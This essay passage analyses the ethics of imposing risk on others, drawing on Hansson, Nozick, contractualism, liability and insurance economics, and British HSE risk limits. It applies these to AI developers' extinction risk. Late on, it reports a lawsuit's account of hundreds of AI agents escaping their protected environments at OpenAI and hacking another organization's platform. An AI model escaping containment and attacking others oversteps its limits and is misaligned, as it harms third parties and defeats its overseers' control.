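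Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. Only one repairman can fix it, and he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to let the gas out, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him.

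If we refuse to send the repairman, about nine more people die on average, and refusing would be hard to defend if the gas threatened a million people. But these totals leave out whether he has volunteered, which most of us would want to know. If he has, sending him no longer looks like sacrificing him, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, takes the stricter view that nobody may sacrifice one person for any number of others. But he accepts that most rights can be overridden. For example, you may take a stranger's boat to rescue someone who is drowning, provided the owner doesn't need it to survive. Steigleder borrows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's terms to say that you infringe the owner's right but don't violate it, because you have a good enough reason.

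### Whether a risk can wrong someone it never harms

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. A right against every risk would stop nearly all activity, but Nozick didn't think we could avoid this by choosing a minimum probability. The natural-rights tradition he was discussing treats stealing even a penny as a violation of the owner's rights, so it sets no minimum size for a harm and has no obvious way to set a minimum probability.

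Nozick also asked when society should forbid a risky act and when it should allow the act as long as the person responsible pays for any damage. He argued that if people could do anything and pay afterwards, others would live in fear of injuries that no payment could make welcome. Paying the injured would not compensate everyone else for their fear. He therefore allowed society to forbid some risky acts outright, but thought it might owe something to the people it restricts, such as an epileptic who may no longer drive. He limited this compensation to ordinary activities that matter in people's lives, so society would owe nothing to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers.

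Payment afterwards works especially badly for fatal risks. In an example from *Is the Risk–Liability Theory*, medical scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor to radiation, which slightly raises his chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits to see whether he falls ill, any award will probably come too late to make up for his loss. If it orders payment at once, it has to treat the exposure itself as grounds for compensation.

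Thomson asked whether imposing a risk is a wrong in its own right. Fear can't fully explain why it would be wrong, because people often don't know about the risks they face. The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein argues that a risk is itself a kind of harm. Another legal scholar, Stephen Perry, disagrees, and Steigleder explains why with the case of a toxin that gives a quarter of exposed workers a severe lung disease. The toxin harms only the workers whose bodies are susceptible to it. The 25% figure describes the group and our ignorance about its members, so the risk isn't a further injury to each worker.

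Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the Manhattan Project's physicists were not completely sure that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström points out that we now know this couldn't have happened, but the people in charge didn't. As far as they knew, they were risking the life of everyone on the planet, and hardly anyone had agreed to it. On Perry's account, they harmed nobody by taking the chance, but he accepts that imposing a risk can infringe our rights, because we have an interest in being secure from harm as well as in avoiding it.

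Hansson imagines an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy transport, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. If only the result mattered, her decision would become the right one as soon as the load was safely across. That standard seems wrong, because she couldn't have used it when she had to decide. An AI developer can't use it either, so a release that turns out to be harmless may still have wronged the people it endangered.

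### Hansson's criterion

In 2003 Hansson proposed a different approach to Nozick's problem. He starts with a right against all risks that other people impose and asks what can override it, rather than asking how improbable a harm must be before a right lapses. He finds the answer by correcting the flaws in simpler rules.

| Nobody may expose a person to a risk unless… | Problem |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | One person can pay for another's gain |
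| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | Anyone could stop all traffic |
| that is true, or several people share the same risk and she gains from the arrangement | People can't exchange risks of different kinds |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class could do all the dangerous work for a tiny gain |
| the system is also fair | Hansson's proposal |

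The final version makes the right a presumption with one exception. Hansson adds that the exception overrides the right without cancelling it, so whoever imposes the risk may still owe the person exposed something, such as an effort to reduce the risk.

Exposing most people to the risks of road traffic is acceptable because they also benefit from it. Drivers endanger one another, but all of them can travel, and people who never drive still benefit from ambulances and deliveries. The risk might be unacceptable in a town without pavements, where children on foot face much of the danger, until the town builds pavements or lowers the speed limit.

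It can be acceptable for a chemical plant to expose its neighbours to risk even if they never use its products. They may use the products of a second plant, whose neighbours use the products of the first. Hansson allows this exchange because both groups gain from it. But if every plant stood in a poor district and most of the products went to rich districts, the arrangement would be unfair even if the poor gained slightly.

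A project to build superintelligence would fail Hansson's criterion today. Drivers endanger each other, but most of the world's eight billion people have no comparable power over an AI company, and they have no guarantee of receiving the longer lives or greater wealth that might make the risk worthwhile. A developer could try to meet this objection by sharing its profits and offering new medicines to everyone. If the offer were credible and fair, and each person's gain outweighed the danger, the criterion could permit even a substantial risk of extinction.

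There is also a loophole, because a developer might say that AI belongs to the general system of technological progress, which has made nearly everyone healthier and richer. By that reasoning, the benefits of vaccines and electricity could justify almost any new danger. A better test is whether adding this particular project to the system improves each person's prospects. Systems of exchange also rely on people who lose today being able to gain later, which extinction would make impossible.

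Steigleder sorts risks by what would happen if everyone were forbidden or allowed to impose them. Forbidding everyday risks such as driving would take away too much freedom, so people may impose them within limits. Other risks would threaten people's well-being too much if everyone were free to impose them, so imposing them requires sufficient reasons. The risk from superintelligence clearly belongs to the second kind, because a ban would restrict very few people and the danger would extend to everyone.

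### Prospects or victims

Contractualists also refuse to add up benefits to different people, but they disagree about when to consider a person's objection. Suppose a disease will leave a million children each without the use of a leg. A vaccine would protect them all from the disease but kill 1 in 100,000, or about ten children.

*Contractualism and social risk* (2015), by the philosopher Johann Frick, defends the *ex ante* view, on which we look at each child's prospects beforehand. A tiny chance of death is better than certain disability, so no child has reason to object to the vaccine. Scanlon has favoured the *ex post* view, on which we look at the people who end up harmed. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg, so we should withhold the vaccine. The same reasoning would seem to forbid aviation and bridge building, which are almost certain to kill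 somebody eventually.

The *ex ante* view also has problems. Imagine that the vaccine can reach the children only through the water supply, and that a blood test would identify the ten who are fatally allergic. Once we have the results, those ten have an overwhelming objection, although no more children will die than before. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, considers this kind of information morally irrelevant and criticizes *ex ante* views for relying on it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view also has trouble explaining why we should compensate the victims, because it is unclear what they can complain about if the policy was in their interest beforehand.

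*On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists should return to the *ex post* view. Suikkanen prefers to count both the harms people suffer and the risks they face. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* recommends discounting a complaint only for objective chance, not for our ignorance. On this view, the allergic children would have a full complaint whether or not anyone tested them, because their biology had already determined that they would be harmed. But nobody would have had a complaint about the nuclear test, since the objective chance of igniting the atmosphere was zero. An AI system's design may already determine whether it would turn against us, in which case the objective chance of disaster is close to 0% or 100%, though nobody knows which.

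For catastrophes, it matters whether people face separate risks or share one. The table compares two activities that endanger all eight billion of us.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that somebody dies | Almost 100% | 1 in a million |
| Chance that everybody dies | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

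On the *ex ante* view, the two activities are equally objectionable, because each person's prospects are the same. On the *ex post* view, the separate risks are highly objectionable, because they are almost certain to produce victims. The shared risk will probably produce none, so it is unclear how much weight to give a complaint that nobody may ever have. If we discount the complaint by its probability, we reach the *ex ante* answer again. If we don't discount it at all, the slightest chance of extinction counts as much as certain extinction, which again leads to paralysis. Neither view therefore provides special protection against a shared catastrophe.

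### Who has to agree

The same risk of death can be a much worse deal for some people than for others. Imagine an island with 75 pensioners, who have five years left to live, and 25 young adults, who have 60. Someone has built a machine that will either give everyone 20 more years or kill them all. If the islanders care only about their average remaining years of life, the highest risk they may take depends on the rule they use to decide.

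| Rule | Highest risk it allows |
|---|---|
| A majority must gain | 80% |
| The total years of life must increase | 52% |
| The person with the most at stake decides | 38% |
| Every person must gain | 25% |

At a 38% risk, each young adult loses about ten and a half years on average and each pensioner gains about as much. At higher risks, the young have the stronger claim, so Frick's view would forbid the machine even though the pensioners outnumber them three to one. A majority vote would not protect the young in this way, because the pensioners could vote for a 79% risk, which would cut a young adult's life expectancy from 60 years to about 17.

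If all the islanders reasoned this way, giving everyone a veto would limit the risk to 25%. In practice, somebody would refuse to accept any risk. Hansson observes that you could stop your neighbours from driving, and they could stop you from heating your house with coal. If doing nothing is also dangerous, somebody could veto that too.

Doctors need a patient's informed consent, but a patient who refuses treatment doesn't prevent anyone else from having it. Häggström thinks geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) is perhaps a closer comparison to advanced AI than medicine, because it would affect virtually everyone. He agrees with Hansson that a procedure with no right to opt out isn't informed consent.

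Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson replies that people have different attitudes to risk, so we can't assume they would all agree. Rawls expected people under such conditions to follow maximin, which might lead them to reject a gamble that they would accept if they reasoned by expected value, as Harsanyi assumed. What people would hypothetically agree to therefore depends on how the philosopher assumes they reason about risk.

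Häggström himself proposes collective consent through democracy. He argues that AI companies owe the public a say even if nobody dies, because their success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. Real consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he saw neither in August 2025. This is a persuasive case for asking people, but an election in one country can't authorize a risk to the rest of the world, children and future generations can't vote in it, and voters can't reverse their decision after an extinction.

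A larger required majority would protect more people. If the islanders required a four-fifths majority, the pensioners couldn't win alone and the highest risk would fall from 80% to 25%. Another option is to set a limit that no vote can raise, much as a constitution protects basic rights, and let voters decide about risks below it. The limit would protect people who might otherwise be outvoted.

Someone still has to choose the figure for acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that society has no accepted risk tolerance for AI, which has let developers make safety claims that nobody can verify. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts responded to 98 statements and generally agreed that several groups of stakeholders should set the thresholds together. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends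 that citizens' assemblies decide how much risk a society is willing to bear, because the question is largely about values and doesn't require members to diagnose an urgent technical problem.

### What the public says it would accept

Recent American polls show widespread worry about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A Politico poll from September 2026, covered in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), also asked about trade-offs. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, gives the poll's results. In that poll, 78% saw at least some risk of AI destroying humanity. To make AI safer, 43% would let the United States fall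 behind other countries, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. On developing more advanced systems, 48% supported a pause and 31% wanted to continue.

Neither side of that poll has the solid majority Häggström asks for. The answers also depend on the question. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe, though the institute campaigns for limits on AI. Read literally, "proven safe" allows no risk, but many respondents may have meant testing like that required for new medicines. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

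A lack of public outcry about a risk doesn't mean people have consented to it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. People may rank a danger low because they feel they can't do anything about it, or because rent and medical bills are more pressing.

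None of these results shows the highest probability of extinction that people would accept. The closest figure comes from Coleman and colleagues, whose median respondent would make preventing extinction society's top priority if its probability reached 30%. But someone can find a 5% risk unacceptable and still put healthcare first. A more useful survey would ask people the highest chance of everyone dying that they would accept in exchange for a specific benefit, such as 20 more years of healthy life. It would also have to include people outside the United States, who make up about 96% of those at risk.

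## When developers gain and the public carries the risk

AI companies can release a new model without the public's agreement. They make most of the decisions about risk themselves and stand to profit from those decisions. Critics call this exploitation, because shareholders would profit from a risk that could kill everybody else. The strength of this complaint depends on how much of AI's value reaches people who own no shares, and on how much developers themselves have to lose.

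### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends starting by identifying people in three roles: those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide whether to take it. One person may have several roles. The analyst then looks for troubling combinations of roles and considers who gets the benefits, whose rights are at stake and who has power over whom. Hansson intends this to supplement the usual estimates of probability and severity.

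The philosopher Jonathan Wolff distinguished five combinations of these roles. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) applies his scheme to AI, and most of the examples below come from that paper.

| Combination | Decides | Benefits | Exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | A | A | A | An investor stakes her own savings |
| Paternalism | A | B | B | A developer decides how safe its self-driving taxi is for passengers |
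| Maternalism | A | B | A | Microsoft promises to pay users' legal costs if work they make with its AI tools infringes copyright |
| Externality | A | A | B | A developer profits from AI-designed surgical tools, while the technician who makes them could suffer from a flawed design |
| Adjudication | A | B | C | A regulator decides whether self-driving taxis may use public roads |

An externality is a warning sign because it gives the decision-maker a reason to take too much risk, a problem economists call moral hazard. Someone who keeps the winnings from a bet but never pays for the losses will find almost any bet attractive.

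Gaining from a risk that others carry isn't proof of wrongdoing, however. Drivers do so when they endanger pedestrians, but they have to obey speed limits. Douglas and colleagues borrow the idea of a "dominating" risk, which exists when the people exposed depend on a more powerful decision-maker and no effective rules restrain that person. Speed limits keep drivers from having this kind of power. American AI developers have had much more freedom. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported in November that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI and that President Trump had so far encouraged the companies to police themselves.

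Anthropic, which sold shares to the public for the first time that month, has tried to separate some of the roles. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove most of its directors. The company must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it materially affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. These arrangements go some way towards making the company weigh the risks it imposes on others, which would otherwise be an externality.

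But the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. People outside the company have no vote unless they buy shares. A duty to balance interests also sets no upper limit on risk, because it only requires weighing the risk against other interests.

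### Developers would die too

Extinction is only partly an externality, because it would kill developers and their families along with everyone else. Developers who resign are still exposed to the risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who quit in September, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

This shared danger gives developers a reason for caution, but a much weaker one than it might seem. At the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life, a 2% risk of death is equivalent to a loss of $200,000. An employee whose shares rise by $5 million gains far more than that. A farmer in Kenya who owns no shares bears the same risk, and she can benefit only from what the AI does.

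Competition weakens the incentive further. Suppose five companies each contribute 2 percentage points to a total extinction risk of 10%. A company that withdraws gives up all its profits, but its staff still face a risk of 8%. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%. He may believe that the danger would be greater if the more careful developers dropped out, which could be true, but every developer has an interest in believing it.

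The personal incentive is weaker still for disasters that most people would survive. If a project had a 2% chance of causing a pandemic that killed 50 million people at random, the expected toll would be a million deaths. But each developer's own risk of death would be only 1 in 8,000, which is worth $1,250 by the same arithmetic.

### Costs that a company never pays

In economics, an "external cost" is a cost of someone's activity that falls on other people, such as illness caused by factory smoke. The standard remedy is to make the factory's owner pay for the damage. The owner then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention is cheaper.

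Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, points out an inconsistency in how experts treat such costs. Mainstream economists won't approve a transfer of money from rich people to a poor woman if the rich people object, but risk analysts will allow the same people to endanger her against her will if they gain enough. Making the rich people pay for any harm they cause would remove part of this inconsistency, but only if they can afford to.

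In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed "judgment-proof" companies, which could cause more damage than they have assets to pay for. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI legal advice, summarizes his result that such a company will disregard any liability beyond what it owns. It then takes too little care, and its victims don't receive full compensation.

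Suppose an AI project will earn its developer $200 billion if all goes well, but has a 2% chance of a disaster that costs the world $20 trillion. The developer can pay at most $500 billion.

| | If all goes well (98%) | If disaster strikes (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | +$200 billion | −$500 billion | +$186 billion |
| Everyone, if only the developer benefits | +$200 billion | −$20,000 billion | −$204 billion |

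The developer should go ahead if it considers only its own money. The world as a whole loses unless other people would gain more than about $208 billion from a successful project.

The developer also has too little reason to make the project safer. Cutting the probability of disaster from 2% to 1% would be worth about $202 billion to everyone together, but only $7 billion to the developer. The developer would therefore refuse to spend $10 billion on a safety measure that achieved this cut, even though the measure would be worth about twenty times as much to everyone together.

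The $500 billion figure is generous. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its shares were briefly worth more than $2 trillion when trading began (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), but that value depends on future profits, and most of it would vanish after a catastrophe, when victims would need the money.

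*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence that companies that could cause environmental damage respond to limited liability as Shavell predicted. In one study it cites, the economist Judson Boomhower looked at oil and gas producers in Texas after the state tightened its rules on financial cover for environmental damage. Some producers, mainly small ones with poor environmental records, left the industry, and pollution fell.

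Even a rich company may avoid paying if its victims can't prove what harmed them. Hansson gives the example of a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 people fall ill, but ten of them would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which ten. Some harms from AI, such as the gradual spread of false beliefs, could be at least as hard to trace.

### Do the benefits go mainly to shareholders?

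The bottom row of the table assumes that nobody but the developer benefits, which is almost never true of a useful invention. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Competitors copy new products and prices fall, so consumers receive nearly all the rest.

If our developer's $200 billion were 2.2% of the total benefit, a successful project would be worth about $9.1 trillion. The expected value for everyone together would change from a loss of $204 billion to a gain of about $8.5 trillion. Even if Nordhaus's estimate is far off, the project is worthwhile overall as long as the developer keeps less than 49% of the benefits.

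But the developer would still take too little care. Halving the risk would still be worth only $7 billion to the developer, while it would now be worth about $291 billion to everyone combined, because it would also make the benefits more likely.

The 2.2% estimate may not be right for AI. It is an average for American business between 1948 and 2001, and AI companies might keep more if a few of them control systems that nobody can copy. We can test it roughly against Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation. If that were 2.2% of the value the company will create, the total would be about $91 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year. That isn't impossible for a technology that might do much of the world's work. If shareholders instead expect the company to create $10 trillion of value, they are expecting to keep about 20% of it.

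Anthropic's recent results look more like what Nordhaus described. Customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and presumably most of them thought the service was worth more than they paid. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of the cost of computing power. However, much of its spending goes to other technology companies, whose shareholders also profit from AI. We also can't infer much from current losses about the profits investors expect later.

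Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, notes that index funds, including those in American retirement accounts, could soon give many ordinary savers a stake in the company. But a fund that buys later pays the market price and misses the early gains, and most of the world's population has no such account.

A large total benefit can also hide individual losses. Suppose a translator loses a $60,000 salary because of AI and saves $2,000 a year on cheaper services. She is much worse off, even if thousands of customers each gain a little. Anthropic warned investors that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. If that happens, Nordhaus's average will be a poor guide to who benefits.

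It is therefore doubtful, at least so far, that developers and shareholders take most of the benefits. Critics have a stronger case when they say that developers take too little care, and that nobody has made sure, as Hansson's right against risk requires, that each person at risk will gain. Nordhaus's figure also measures the value of having an invention at all, which is much greater than the value of having it six months sooner.

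### Liability, insurance and shared profits

Strict liability would make developers pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, which is difficult when nobody agrees on what careful AI development involves. But strict liability alone doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. Our developer would still expect to gain $186 billion, because that figure already assumes it pays everything it can.

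Making a developer pay the full $20 trillion, if it somehow could, might cause the opposite problem. A developer that keeps only 2.2% of the benefits would then refuse any risk of disaster above about 1%, even though everyone together would gain from the project at any risk below about 31%. Judged by total costs and benefits, full liability would therefore block many worthwhile projects unless the developer also received more of the value it created for others.

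In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed using smaller accidents to charge developers for disasters they could never pay for. If an AI caused a modest harm that could easily have been much worse, a court could add punitive damages for the larger risk. In our example, the developer's assets leave an expected $390 billion of harm uncovered. If we expected ten smaller accidents over the life of the project, punitive damages of $39 billion per accident would cover that amount. But if there were only a 40% chance of a single smaller accident, the damages would have to be $975 billion, almost twice what the developer can pay. If no smaller accident came before the disaster, the developer would pay no punitive damages in advance.

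*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) criticizes the proposal on other grounds, arguing that such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts and juries would also have to estimate how closely each accident was related to a larger risk, so developers would have only a vague idea of which dangers to reduce. The paper instead recommends a government scheme that charges each developer according to the risk it creates and covers losses too large for private insurers.

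Insurance has to be compulsory to correct the problem, because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against losses it would never pay. The premium makes the developer pay for the risk before any harm occurs. A fair premium for the whole $20 trillion would be $400 billion, and halving the risk would save the developer $200 billion. This is a powerful incentive to reduce the risk, but only if an insurer can pay the claim and estimate the risk well enough to set the premium. Anthropic has warned investors that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

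An unlimited insurance requirement might therefore amount to a ban, but a strange one, because it would depend on the size of the possible loss and hardly on its probability. An insurer that doesn't have $20 trillion can't honestly promise to pay it, whether the chance of disaster is 2% or one in a billion.

The nuclear industry avoids this difficulty by capping liability. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator of a large reactor buys insurance for its own plant. If an accident at any of the plants costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute. Together these sources provide about $16 billion. If an accident cost $200 billion, victims would have to rely on Congress for the rest.

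*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for specified catastrophes up to a cap, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, which would reduce litigation and allow insurers to offer more cover. The cap would be well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, and developers would have to carry insurance up to that amount. The paper also recommends keeping premiums affordable because AI benefits the public. Unlike a hard limit on risk, a liability cap restricts how much a company pays for an accident but not how likely the accident may be.

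AI companies could also promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, an arrangement often called a windfall clause. This addresses the complaint about unfair gains more directly than insurance does, but it doesn't make anyone safer unless smaller profits slow the race. If our developer shared half of its $200 billion equally among eight billion people, each would receive $12.50, but a 2% chance of a $20 trillion loss costs each of them $50 on average.

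The table compares these remedies, assuming that premiums exactly match expected claims.

| Rule | Developer's expected gain | Does it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability up to its $500 billion in assets | $186 billion | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance with a $1 trillion cap | $176 billion | Yes |
| Liability as in the first row, with half of profits given away | $88 billion | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $20 trillion | −$204 billion | No |

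None of these rules directly forbids the project. The last one stops it only because the developer can't afford the premium, and a developer that expected to earn $500 billion would pay and go ahead. The capped scheme would stop our developer only if the cap were at least about $9.8 trillion.

### Why no payment can cover extinction

All these schemes fail if the disaster kills everyone, since nobody would be left to sue or pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* concedes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks.

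If the 2% disaster in our example were human extinction instead of a $20 trillion loss, the developer would never have to pay the $500 billion, because no one would be left to sue. Its expected gain would rise from $186 billion to $196 billion. The law of damages therefore perversely gives a company slightly less financial reason to avoid human extinction than to avoid a disaster that people survive.

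Punitive damages for smaller accidents could still discourage some extinction risks, as long as such accidents happened first and served as warnings. A government could also charge developers for a risk before they took it. At $10 million per life, the charge for a 2% chance of killing eight billion people would be $1,600 trillion, more than ten times the world's annual output. Our developer, with $200 billion at stake, could afford the charge only if the risk were below about 1 in 400,000.

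Such a charge would be very strict, but it would allow more risk as the expected benefits grew. A developer that expected to earn $2 trillion could pay for a risk of 1 in 40,000. The charge would also depend on a probability that nobody can measure reliably, and it could compensate people only for being put at risk, because if the catastrophe happened they would lose the money along with everything else.

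### Asking a court to stop the risk

In November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking the court to forbid the risk instead of making the companies pay for it. The plaintiffs were Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under this law, but they can ask a judge to stop a practice.

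Swenson reports that the plaintiffs want the companies to stop developing or deploying new AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. By 13 November, no court had ruled on the case and no defendant had filed a response.

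Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning about insurance. They also describe a July incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another organization's platform. OpenAI discovered the incident only days later.

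These statements make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger as fantasy, but they don't show that any company has broken the law. Amodei's figure is about the future of AI in general, and he could say that his company is trying to lower it. A private plaintiff under this law must also have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to show when the catastrophe hasn't happened.

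The suit has a clear advantage over liability and insurance because a judge could act before the harm occurs. But an order would bind only the defendants, so other developers could continue. The court might also consider benefits, since one test California courts use for unfair practices weighs the harm to victims against the usefulness of the practice. The companies could then defend themselves by pointing to the diseases AI might cure.

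## Fixed limits on risk in industrial and nuclear safety

Unlike a judge who weighs harms against benefits, British safety regulators have a figure that marks when a risk is too high. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station called Sizewell B, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. Until then, most people in the field had regarded this as a question for experts. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in response in 1988, and in its 2001 guide it extended the same scheme to every kind of workplace hazard.

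### Three criteria and three regions

Regulators of health, safety and the environment generally rely on three criteria, which HSE calls equity, utility and technology. Under the equity criterion, everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, usually set as a hard limit on each individual's risk. The utility criterion is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The technology criterion requires the best available controls in all circumstances.

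Each criterion causes problems when regulators use it alone. The equity criterion can lead them to assume the worst case, which exaggerates risks and results in precautions that cost far more than they are worth. The utility criterion sets no upper limit on risk. The technology criterion leaves out cost, so it could require a furniture factory to be as clean as one that makes medicines.

HSE combines the three by dividing risks into regions. The figures are annual probabilities of death for one person.

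| Region | Workers | Public | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Continue for the sake of the benefits, but keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more |

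Equity sets the upper limit on risk, utility matters most below that limit, and good technical practice applies throughout. A "tolerable" risk is one we live with to secure some benefit, but keep under review and reduce when we can. It differs from an "acceptable" risk, which we are prepared to take more or less as it is.

HSE chose one in a million a year as the lower boundary because it is very small compared with the ordinary risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, but it saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. For comparison, lightning kills about 1 person in 10 million each year, and someone who goes solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying from it each year.

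The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers. It applies to people who have a risk imposed on them for the good of society, and HSE observed in 1988 that people expect such risks to be far lower than those they choose. HSE usually calculates the risk for a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, so an employer cannot meet the limit by replacing workers every few months.

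HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the annual risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,000 in construction, all far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE based the limits on the activities that are hardest to control, so most industries meet them easily.

Public concern often influences regulation more than the level of risk does. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although the risk of death had historically been low.

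### What "reasonably practicable" requires

The upper limits rarely matter, so most decisions depend on the rule for the tolerable region. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE suggests that chemical plant operators ask what more they could do to reduce the risk and why they haven't done it.

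The law doesn't define "grossly disproportionate". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, explained how inspectors should apply the test to sites that could have major chemical accidents. It assumed that a company whose risk is in the tolerable region should spend at least £1 to prevent £1 of harm, and more as the risk approaches the upper limit, with £10 as a possible maximum. The machine guard in our factory example cost £60,000 a year and prevented £18,000 of harm, a ratio of 3.3. The factory could probably refuse to buy it if the risk were close to 1 in a million, but not if it were close to 1 in 1,000.

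This test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. It does not compare the benefits of the whole activity with its risks, so a factory can't refuse to buy the guard just because its products are very profitable. Those benefits matter when the only precaution left is to close the factory, because the cost of closing it is everything it would have produced.

### How hard the limits are

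HSE's guide could support an absolute ban, a hard limit or a presumption, but in practice its limits work as presumptions. HSE describes the numbers as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and it allows an activity in the unacceptable region to continue for "exceptional reasons". For example, emergency services staff may briefly face an intolerable risk while saving lives. Most people would make the same judgement about the taxi with a dying passenger.

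The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees Britain's nuclear sites, has a similar set of limits, with another exception that is harder to reconcile with a hard limit. Under a July 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, an old plant that exceeds the limits may keep running if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. ONR also expects a plan to reduce the risk later. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting the plant down. The exception can therefore allow a plant to exceed a limit when meeting it would be very expensive, which is when a limit matters most. The limits also have no legal force of their own.

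HSE comes closest to an absolute ban when it calls some consequences "too extreme" at any likelihood, but it doesn't name them there. The bans it describes elsewhere have other grounds. Britain prohibits 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, because it is so hard to contain that controlling it would take disproportionate effort when alternatives exist. It also prohibits certain lead glazes, which poisoned pottery workers until manufacturers developed safer ones. Britain bars people under 18 from some kinds of work with lead, mainly because the public objects to their doing it.

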